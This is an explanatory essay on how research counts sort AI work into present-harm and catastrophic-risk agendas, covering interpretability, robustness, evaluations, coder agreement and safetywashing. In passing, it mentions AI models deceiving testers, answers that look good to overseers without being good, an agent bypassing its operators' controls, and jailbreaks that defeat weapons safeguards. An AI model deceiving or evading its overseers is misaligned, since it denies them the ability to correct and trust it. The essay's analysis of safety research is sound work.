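# Classifying AI research that serves both present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas

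## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the research that addresses both

Research and institution-building to reduce the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two agendas. Present-harm work addresses harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. Catastrophic-risk work addresses very large harms from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control.

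People concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its catastrophic risks have argued for years about which agenda should get resources. Some hold that catastrophic risk takes money and attention that should go to people AI is hurting now. Others hold that hardly anyone works on catastrophic risk. Both sides cite counts, but much of the work they count, such as research on how models work inside or how to test them, helps with both problems. The totals therefore depend on how the person counting classifies this shared work.

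Müller and Spielkamp make the first complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities.) They write that two schools of thought "receive outsized resources": effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do good, and longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. One of their examples is $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy directed to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That sum supports the complaint to the extent that it funded work of little use against today's harms. If some of it funded better ways to explain automated decisions, for example,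 that part also belongs to the present-harm agenda.

The claim of neglect usually rests on a share of publications. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They drew on two counts. The first, from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covers research on making models reliable, understanding their inner workings, and teaching them what people want. The second, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a definition of AI safety that also includes bias. The 1–3% therefore includes plenty of work on present harms, and a count of catastrophic-risk work alone would be smaller. The figure can't show which of the two agendas is ahead, because Bengio and colleagues were comparing safety with research that makes AI more powerful.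 They asked for more money for "AI safety and ethical use" together.

A more recent estimate has the same weakness. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026, estimates that "only a few thousand" people are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Whether that is right depends on who is counted, for example whether a doctoral student who studies errors in image classifiers is included.

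### Two agendas, two communities

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" name two research communities, but people often use the terms to mean the two agendas. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that the two communities rarely write papers together. They trace AI safety to philosophical writing on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A later research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recast the worries in that writing as engineering problems, such as systems that exploit loopholes in their reward signal. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, and ethics researchers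 that it is reproducing an old injustice at scale.

The two communities also publish differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics has two main conferences of its own, while AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference and its researchers release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

Neither name matches its agenda. ETO's definition of AI safety includes research on preventing a credit-scoring algorithm from illegally rejecting applicants of a certain race, even though that discrimination is clearly a present harm. ETO reasons that safety research is about making systems do what their designers intended, and the designers presumably didn't intend to discriminate. The same definition excludes an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments, because the effect is too indirect.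 ETO's total is therefore not a measure of catastrophic-risk work, since it includes research on present harms and omits some research on catastrophic risks.

The term "AI ethics" can be just as broad. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) use "AI ethics and society" for the whole field, including catastrophic-risk work such as a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a stated "focus on extreme risks".

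### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Another common description of the divide contrasts near-term issues with long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone reviewed other authors' definitions and found four separate questions in them.

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now, or effects much further off?
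- Certainty: does it concern problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it concern effects of every size, or mainly very large ones?

The answers to all four questions are matters of degree, and the same issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. An algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, so the capability is current but the impact is long-term. Definitions sometimes mix the questions. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

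This has led people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's view that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, Etzioni and Bostrom mostly disagree about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk today, and a debate about timing could not settle that.

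Another problem with the capability question is that its answer changes over time. Software that carries out long computer tasks on its own would have been an advanced-AI topic in 2020, but 80,000 Hours lists it among the things AI products already do. The classification of a paper on supervising such software could change from long-term to near-term even though its text stayed the same.

Sorting research by harm, as the terms "present-harm" and "catastrophic-risk" do, avoids some of these problems but not all. "Present" mostly describes timing and certainty, while "catastrophic" describes severity, so one harm can be both. Silva and Oduro (2026), for example, argue in *Whose Safety?* that racism against Black people is a catastrophe already under way. A harm can also be neither, such as a moderately bad effect that arrives in five or ten years. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that thinking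 in two clusters had led researchers to neglect this middle ground.

### Work that serves both agendas

Dual-purpose work is work that can reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. "Dual-use", by contrast, describes things that people can use for good or ill. Five kinds of dual-purpose work appear repeatedly in the counts.

Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs. It includes explaining those outputs to people and analyzing the model's internal workings. A rejected loan applicant could use an explanation to contest the decision, and a developer could use the internal analysis to look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers.

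Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs. Toner and Acharya give the example of a vision system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has put a few stickers on it. A chatbot's safeguards against giving weapons advice can also fail when someone words a request cleverly.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers can use them to compare a model's error rates across groups of people, or to find out whether it could help somebody make a pathogen.

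Incident reporting means collecting records of AI failures and near misses so that others can learn from them. The same office could receive reports of both a wrongly stopped benefit payment and an AI agent that bypassed its operators' controls.

Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, standards and legal powers that let public bodies and auditors oversee AI. An agency that hires engineers to inspect recruitment software can also have them question a developer about its most powerful model.

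Bengio and colleagues argue that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, so investment in governance and safety can help address several risks at once. Müller and Spielkamp grant that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but they object that cooperation breaks down once one side treats extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. Their objection is about who sets priorities, so a person can accept it and still think that a given piece of interpretability research helps everybody. But showing that research is dual-purpose won't alone satisfy someone who is worried about who controls the budget.

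### Four tests of where a piece of work belongs

Suppose that somebody nonetheless has to put a paper or a grant on one side. There are four obvious things to go by.

The easiest test to apply is which research community a paper comes from, since author names and venues are public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their collection of papers largely this way. They classed everything from the two main ethics conferences as ethics, and took their safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 labs and individual researchers. They also report that ethics papers now deal with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Under the community test, such a paper counts as ethics whatever the safeguards were meant to prevent.

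A second test is who funded the research. A grant from a foundation concerned about extinction suggests a catastrophic-risk agenda, and one from a civil rights funder suggests a present-harm agenda. The test doesn't help classify the many projects that run on general science funding.

Classifying research by its stated aim can mislead, because authors write for their readers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that most work relevant to preventing human extinction is also relevant to smaller safety and ethics problems, so researchers are more likely to explain it by those more concrete applications. The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 for an academic audience. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of that audience would not have been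 receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and went through many of the same research areas again with that risk as the reason for them. Someone sorting by stated aim could classify the two texts differently. Authors can also emphasize catastrophic risk if that is what funders support.

The last way to classify the work is by its likely effect, meaning which harms it would reduce if it succeeded. This is surely the closest of the four to what people care about. It is also the hardest to apply because it requires a forecast, and people who disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous will forecast differently. Dual-purpose work would usually reduce both kinds of harm, so this test doesn't help someone who has to choose one category.

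The tests can give very different results for the same paper. A real example is "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, published in 2014, when convolutional networks were becoming the standard design for recognising images. Zeiler and Fergus traced the activity of units deep inside such a network back to the image to show which patterns had activated a unit. Their paper is the most cited in the interpretability research that Toner and Acharya identified, with more than twice as many citations as the next.

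The paper belongs to neither side by community, funder or stated aim. It was written by computer vision researchers at New York University and published at a computer vision conference. Its acknowledgements credit the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and a Sloan fellowship. Its stated aim was ordinary machine learning: to find out why these networks classify images so well and how to improve them. The researchers used their pictures to design a network that scored higher. Judged by likely effect, however, the paper is relevant to both sides, because methods for seeing what a network responds to can help expose a classifier that relies on skin colour and can help check what a much more powerful model has learned. Toner and Acharya counted the research cluster around the paper as AI safety.

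The tests can easily contradict each other. If a foundation worried about extinction had funded the same experiments, and the researchers had presented them at a fairness conference as a way to catch bias, the work would count as catastrophic-risk research under the funder test but as present-harm research under the community and stated-aim tests.

### Codebooks, and whether coders agree

Researchers who count thousands of papers or grants can't argue about each one, so they write a codebook that defines the classes and gives rules for borderline cases. Most codebooks in this area call for exclusive coding, in which each item goes into exactly one class. A coder (a person or, increasingly, a language model) then reads each title and abstract and assigns the class.

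Even a careful codebook leaves doubtful cases. In their codebook for counting conference papers, Silva and Oduro classify interpretability that gives general insight into how models represent things as safety, explanation aimed at affected people as ethics, and explanation of narrow models as a separate category, reliability. Zeiler and Fergus's paper is too old for their sample, but two sensible coders could easily disagree about whether it belongs under safety or reliability.

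Researchers measure how often that happens by having two coders label the same items and comparing the results. The percentage of matches overstates how reliable their labels are, because two people labelling at random will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

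In a hypothetical example, two coders each sort two batches of 100 papers into present-harm and catastrophic-risk work. In the first batch, each coder puts 50 papers in each class. In the second, each coder classifies 90 papers as present-harm and 10 as catastrophic-risk.

| | Even batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose present-harm | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose catastrophic-risk | 40 | 0 |
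| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

For the lopsided batch, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is slightly worse than chance. It is this low because, as the table shows, the coders match on 80 papers but never agree that a paper is about catastrophic risk. A count of catastrophic-risk papers from this batch would therefore be noise, despite the 80% agreement.

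Real studies run into milder versions of this. When Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count, the models agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.46. By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. (Kappa can be too harsh when one label dominates, and a rival measure that is less sensitive to this gave 0.79.)

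Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper brings together the concerns of both fields, then scored a subset of 272 papers themselves. Agreement between their scores and the model's had a kappa of 0.38. They then reviewed the disagreements and changed their own scores where the model's reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.62. The first figure is the better guide to how differently two readers judge work that spans both fields, because they scored the papers before seeing the model's reasons.

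Kappa measures only whether coders apply the codebook in the same way, so a high value would not show that the classification is correct either. If the codebook puts all interpretability research under catastrophic risk, two careful coders will get a kappa close to 1 while misclassifying every paper on explaining loan rejections to applicants.

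## How interpretability and robustness research serve both agendas

A rejected loan applicant and a developer who suspects a model of deceiving its testers both want to know why the model did what it did, but they need different kinds of explanation. The applicant needs a true explanation that she can understand and use, such as that the bank would have approved the loan if she had owed €4,000 less. She can check the figure, pay off some debt or appeal without knowing how the model works inside. The developer has to examine the model's internals, because a deceptive model could give a plausible but false explanation in words.

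Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a rough split between explanations and internals in the ethics and safety papers they collected. Ethics researchers wrote about automated decisions that came with no explanation, an unsuitable one, or one that the person affected couldn't act on. Safety researchers mostly studied models' internals in order to understand, monitor and control them. But this split doesn't match the one between present harms and catastrophic risks, because researchers who study a model's internals may also find discrimination, which is a present harm.

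### One method, two uses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did exactly that with a small language model called Pythia-70M. Inside such a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model turns one list into another. The positions in these lists, which Marks and colleagues call neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often activates for several unrelated things. So they trained sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" taken from a much larger stock. For a list of numbers x, the result looks like this:

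x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed pattern of numbers that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the given text. The term b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both a large ε and large values of f, so for any one text nearly all the f's are zero. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the list has positions, so some features can be very specific, such as one that makes words associated with women more likely.

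The next step is finding which features matter for a particular result. Marks and colleagues estimated how much the result would change if each feature were switched off, by setting its f to zero. They made these estimates from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, because switching off so many features one by one would take far too long. The features with the largest effects, together with the connections between them, form the "circuit". On a grammar task (choosing a verb form to match its subject), a circuit of fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The choice of features over neurons may matter less than this suggests, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports in its title that neurons can give compact circuits too.

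Marks and colleagues then used the method to repair a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. They deliberately trained it on only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did. When they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, they found that it had mostly learned to detect gender.

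The circuit behind the classifier's answers had 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts in which each feature was most active and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, such as those that promoted female-associated language, and set them to zero. In a further version, they also retrained the edited classifier on the same lopsided biographies.

| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Answer matches profession, worst group |
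|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The "worst group" is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier classified least accurately. A figure near 50% in the gender column means the answers no longer track gender. Nobody had to know in advance that gender was the problem, or to label any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

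A company whose recruitment software penalises women could try the same thing, but the bottom row of the table shows that balanced training data works just as well without interpretability. The forum post *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues more generally that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine learning when a bad behavior is easy to elicit and detect. A lot of discrimination is easy to detect, because an auditor can change the name on an application and see whether the score changes. Interpretability is more useful when balanced data doesn't exist, or when nobody has thought to check for the bias.

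That is also why the method might help with catastrophic risk. Developers train advanced models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. As long as people can check the answers, being good and looking good to the overseer go together, just as being a nurse and being a woman did in the training biographies. On harder tasks, an answer could look good without being good, and developers would have no balanced data to fix the problem because nobody would know which answers were really good. Marks and colleagues give this worry as one reason for their method. Samuel Marks now leads a team with a similar goal at the AI company Anthropic. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the team wants to judge AI systems by whether anything about their internal reasoning is suspicious, for example to detect lies that people couldn't spot from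 the output.

It's much less certain that the procedure would work there. Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and a feature for gender is easy to recognise once found. It would be far harder to tell a feature that represents "true" from one that represents "what a well-informed person would believe". The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and an unwanted process could be in that remainder. So the method has been shown to work against a present harm on a small scale, but its use against a catastrophic one is still only a proposal.

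A more recent safety tool gets models to describe their own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a language model extra training, each in a different chosen behavior. They then trained one small add-on that makes every copy state what it has learned. The add-on also worked on models whose extra training was done in very different ways, and it detected attacks that use encryption to hide what a model is being taught. This method is closer to questioning a model than to examining its internals. It could also serve the present-harm agenda, for example by helping a bank check whether a model it had bought had learned to favor certain applicants.

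Ethics researchers have also begun to take an interest in models' internals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two papers from one of the two main ethics conferences. A 2025 paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi examines the philosophy of explanation in interpretability research. A study by Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey examines how AI-generated explanations affect people's perception of altered and synthetic media. The second paper bears more directly on a present harm, and it concerns explanations for people.

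### What "mechanistic" means

Research on models' internals usually goes by the name "mechanistic interpretability". It would be convenient for anyone counting papers if that name reliably picked out safety research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain why it doesn't. They found people using the word in four ways:

- for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
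- for any research that describes a model's internals;
- for anything produced by one particular community of researchers;
- for all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The third meaning arose by historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. In 2021 the group around this work switched to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, was already one of the most popular in their field.

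The newcomers often had backgrounds outside that field, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they thought language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better would help. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing published methods. Many of them had not known the other community existed.

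Attempts to separate the two groups on technical grounds failed. A popular guide by the researcher Neel Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Mechanistic researchers also later adopted saliency methods, which the term was supposed to exclude. Established researchers then began calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that label (charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants).

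Counting papers that contain the word "mechanistic" therefore measures membership of a community as well as a kind of research. Part of any rise in the total after 2023 would come from people relabelling what they already did. Membership has also become a weaker guide to purpose. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and one of those who had complained, co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Saphra, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe's history would place among the established researchers, co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety.

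### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Robustness research deals with two main problems. One is distribution shift, where a system is used on data unlike the data it learned from, as happened when the job classifier first had to classify male nurses. The other is adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen or altered to make the system fail.

Suppose developers train a system to detect skin cancer mostly on photographs of pale skin. The disease can look different on darker skin, so the system misses more cancers in patients with dark skin. Its average accuracy may still be high if few of the test patients had dark skin. Now suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse typical requests for help making weapons. When a request looks different enough from the training examples, the chatbot answers it. In both cases, the system learned a rule that fit its training examples but didn't work well enough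 on cases that differed from them.

More varied training examples might help with both failures, and so might detecting inputs that are unlike the training data and passing them to a person. Testers in both settings also have to look at the worst cases, since the average can hide them.

One important difference is that a person who wants a weapon, unlike a patient, is trying to defeat the system and can keep trying until something works. A diagnostic tool that is right 99 times out of 100 for every group of patients would be very good, but a safeguard with the same success rate isn't much use against someone who can make a thousand attempts. The two fields also tend to measure different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers on distribution shift are mostly about lost performance, while ethics papers are often about the effects on fairness. A method that improves performance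 equally for everyone would look like a success on the first measure and change nothing on the second.

### Robustness or just better AI?

Some robustness research may also serve neither agenda in particular and simply make AI more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing* for a wide range of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

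They first gave each model a capability score. For 26 chat models, they collected results on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of the 12 results that varied most between models. This combination was the capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

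Ren and colleagues then compared the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

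| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Language questions that people wrote to fool older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Language tasks with typos and altered wording (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 0.66, 0.46 |
| Natural photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 0.98 |
| Resistance to images altered to cause errors (PGD) | −0.42 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three sets) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
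| Bias (BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval) | −0.37, 0.29, 0.33 |
| Bias (BBQ Disambiguated, Winogender) | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons (WMDP) | −0.88, −0.81, −0.86 |

Robustness benchmarks differ in how closely they track general capability. A high score on ANLI or ImageNet-A probably reflects little more than a model's general capability. The altered wording in AdvGLUE hardly changed the correlation with capability, which was already 0.62 for the ordinary versions of the same tasks. By contrast, the more capable models in the sample were, if anything, somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. The weapons benchmark has the strongest negative correlations with capability because more capable models know more, including about weapons.

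Across all the areas they examined, Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. These included tests of whether a model avoids common misconceptions (a correlation of 0.81) and recognises moral considerations (0.82). The researchers did not test interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

They also describe how ordinary capability research comes to count as safety research. One way is "safety by association", where people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. Some of these papers, they write, are "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like standard capability work. Much the same happened to the word "mechanistic". Another way is that researchers describe their work in terms of safety because grant-makers want to hear it.

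Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a safety benchmark isn't necessarily good just because it has a low correlation with capability scores. A high correlation is also hard to interpret, because it measures how closely two scores move together but not how much one changes with the other. In the comments on a forum post about the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), nostalgebraist asked what the paper meant by "slope", a term that appears next to correlation in a diagram but not in the account of the methods. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope of the line through the data is r × (s₂/s₁), where s₁ is the spread of the capability scores and s₂ the spread of the safety scores. If every model scores between 80 and 81 on a safety test, the correlation could be 0.9 and a company that built a much more capable model would still gain less than a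 point, which is too little to advertise as a large improvement in safety.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found this with safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. With seven models, refusing harmful tasks seemed to trade off strongly against correctly recognising harmless behavior, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The choice of metric also mattered. On R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of agents' behavior are unsafe, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 for one measure of accuracy and 0.16 for another. Ren and colleagues had a somewhat larger sample, but it's from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

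Their warning that developers were reporting BBQ Disambiguated as a safety result, even though it mostly measures capability, has held up well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently, so a paper that improves the score on one "bias" benchmark may do little to improve it on another.

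This kind of test can help exclude general AI research, but it can't sort the remaining work into the two agendas. Several bias benchmarks and all the jailbreak benchmarks came out as distinct from capability, and the correlations don't show which harm a benchmark is about.

### Shared problems, separate papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure directly how much AI ethics and AI safety research overlap. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They listed 60 risks that ethics researchers study and 56 that safety researchers study, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then read every paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories, first using only the lists for its own field and then using both fields' lists together. If an ethics paper received a safety category in the second round, or the reverse, that was a sign of common ground.

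Seven kinds of risk stood out as common to both fields:

- lack of interpretability;
- badly specified requirements and capabilities;
- unreliable benchmarks and irreproducible results;
- inadequate governance;
- lack of transparency about data;
- distribution shift;
- malicious use.

This common ground extends to papers that don't engage with the other field. Among those, 17% of the categories given to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of the categories given to safety papers came from the ethics lists. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, partly because only one person did the coding and nobody repeated it independently, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between coders. The lists also overlap. "Jailbreaking" is on the safety list and "jailbreaking and cyberattacks" is on the ethics list, so some of the crossings may be a choice between two names for the same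 thing. Both fields would still be studying jailbreaking, but different wording in the lists could have produced quite different percentages.

In a separate analysis, a language model sorted the papers by how they treat the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and another 59 papers as "critical bridging", meaning they take the disagreements seriously and look for ways to work together. The remaining papers either attacked the other field or acknowledged it without really engaging with it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a subset themselves, with a final kappa of 0.68 for whether a paper engages with the other field and 0.62 for whether it brings the two fields' concerns together.

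None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness, although about 20% of the disengaged papers do. At that rate, about 12 bridging papers would address it, so their absence is very unlikely to be due to chance. Transparency and interpretability methods show a milder version of the same pattern, appearing in 18.6% of disengaged papers but in only 3.4% to 9.7% of papers in the other three groups. However, differences of this kind were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

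The two fields share many problems but hardly ever discuss each other, least of all in technical papers. This is probably because researchers who invent a defence against altered images, for example, write about the attack, the defence and the results, and have no particular reason to mention the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers discussing both fields are mostly about values and governance. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which is a harsh description of a paper that only reports an experiment.

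### Stated aim or potential use

Almost no robustness research is dual-purpose if a paper has to discuss both fields to qualify, but if its results only need to be usable against both kinds of harm, nearly 700 papers in this collection might qualify, based on the 20% figure for disengaged papers.

The first standard is too strict. Researchers don't list every use of their work, and a paper could mention both misdiagnosed patients and weapons without citing anyone from the other field. The second is too loose, because faster computer chips could also help with both kinds of harm, and no one would call them safety research. The results in *Safetywashing* suggest that some of what is called robustness research resembles faster chips in this respect.

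A more defensible standard would be to classify a method by what someone has shown it can do. Sparse feature circuits would then count as present-harm work with a possible catastrophic-risk use, even though worry about advanced AI was one of the main reasons for developing them. The drawback is that demonstrations take time. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of what units in a network respond to had no demonstrated use against either kind of harm, and a lot of research from 2026 will have none yet either.

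Even a method that has proved useful against both kinds of harm may not reduce both at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues' observation that methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalised groups. They also cite Ghazi and colleagues' proof that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. A hospital that wanted its diagnostic system to withstand hostile inputs might therefore have to accept weaker protection for its patients' records.

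## How evaluations, incident reporting and governance capacity serve both agendas

To find out how much privacy it was giving up for robustness, the hospital would have to test its system for both, and it could use many of the same tools each time. Evaluations of different AI risks generally overlap in this way. A tester needs software that sends questions to a model, records the answers and scores them. She also needs access to the model, sometimes in a version without its usual safeguards, and she has to decide how many questions are enough and whether to trust an automatic grader. Because companies have reasons to rate their own models favorably, someone outside the company should be able to repeat the tests.

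An evaluator can use the same software for both agendas. She could send a model a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or a thousand programs with a security flaw to find. The harm she looks for and the result at which somebody has to act are specific to each agenda.

Evaluation skills carry over between the two agendas less well than the software does. A bias test usually compares averages, such as the scores a model gives to men's and women's applications, under the conditions in which people will use the model. A dangerous-capability test measures the best the model can do, so testers give it tools, time and many attempts. Testers who give up too early might call a model safe when they have only prompted it badly. A team with years of experience in one kind of test could do the other kind poorly.

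### One model's tests

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, which describes how they tested it. Anthropic's card for its Claude Sonnet 5 model includes these tests:

| Test | Question | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym, Firefox 147 | Can the model find or exploit flaws in software? | Cyberattacks of any size |
| BBQ | Does it rely on stereotypes about social groups? | Discrimination |
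| Political bias | Does it treat opposing political views evenly? | Unfair influence on opinion |
| Election integrity | Does it help people mislead voters? | Damage to elections |
| Child safety | Does it help people exploit children? | Abuse |

Most rows in the table concern present harms, but the four hacking tests serve both agendas. Criminals already break into hospital and company computers, and a model that makes this easier does harm now. A model that could shut down a power grid would be a catastrophic risk, and the same tests would give some warning of it.

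Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test that the company ran on six models. The test makes matching requests from opposite political positions, and a language model grades each pair of answers. Researchers could use the same kind of comparison to study whether a model gives more dangerous help to one kind of user than another.

Anthropic uses the hacking results to help decide what users may do with a model, though, and the bias results to compare it with earlier models. Sonnet 5 was much worse at hacking than Mythos 5, so it got safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are better at hacking than Sonnet 5 but also far behind Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5's hacking results came with quite detailed rules. Users may have it search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, where attackers more often look. On bias, both cards report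 that the new model performs about as well as earlier ones.

### Which results trigger action

Rules of the first sort come from frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do if a model reaches a given capability level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's framework calls Critical. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

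Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so they would not require a developer to act if a model did worse for Black users in hiring or housing. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. The model developer Cohere covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

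In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose a much broader approach that tests a model's capabilities, then studies what happens when people use it, and then its effects on society. They argue that whether a capability causes harm depends on the context.

This approach works for either agenda. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, testers could check whether it gives Black and white patients with the same illness the same score, then whether nurses overrule it when it's wrong, and then whether some neighbourhoods end up with worse care. For biological weapons, they could check whether a model knows the relevant laboratory steps, then whether a novice gets further with it than with a search engine, and then whether attempted attacks become more common. But Weidinger and colleagues found that safety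 evaluation consisted mainly of capability tests, and most rows in the table above also describe capability tests.

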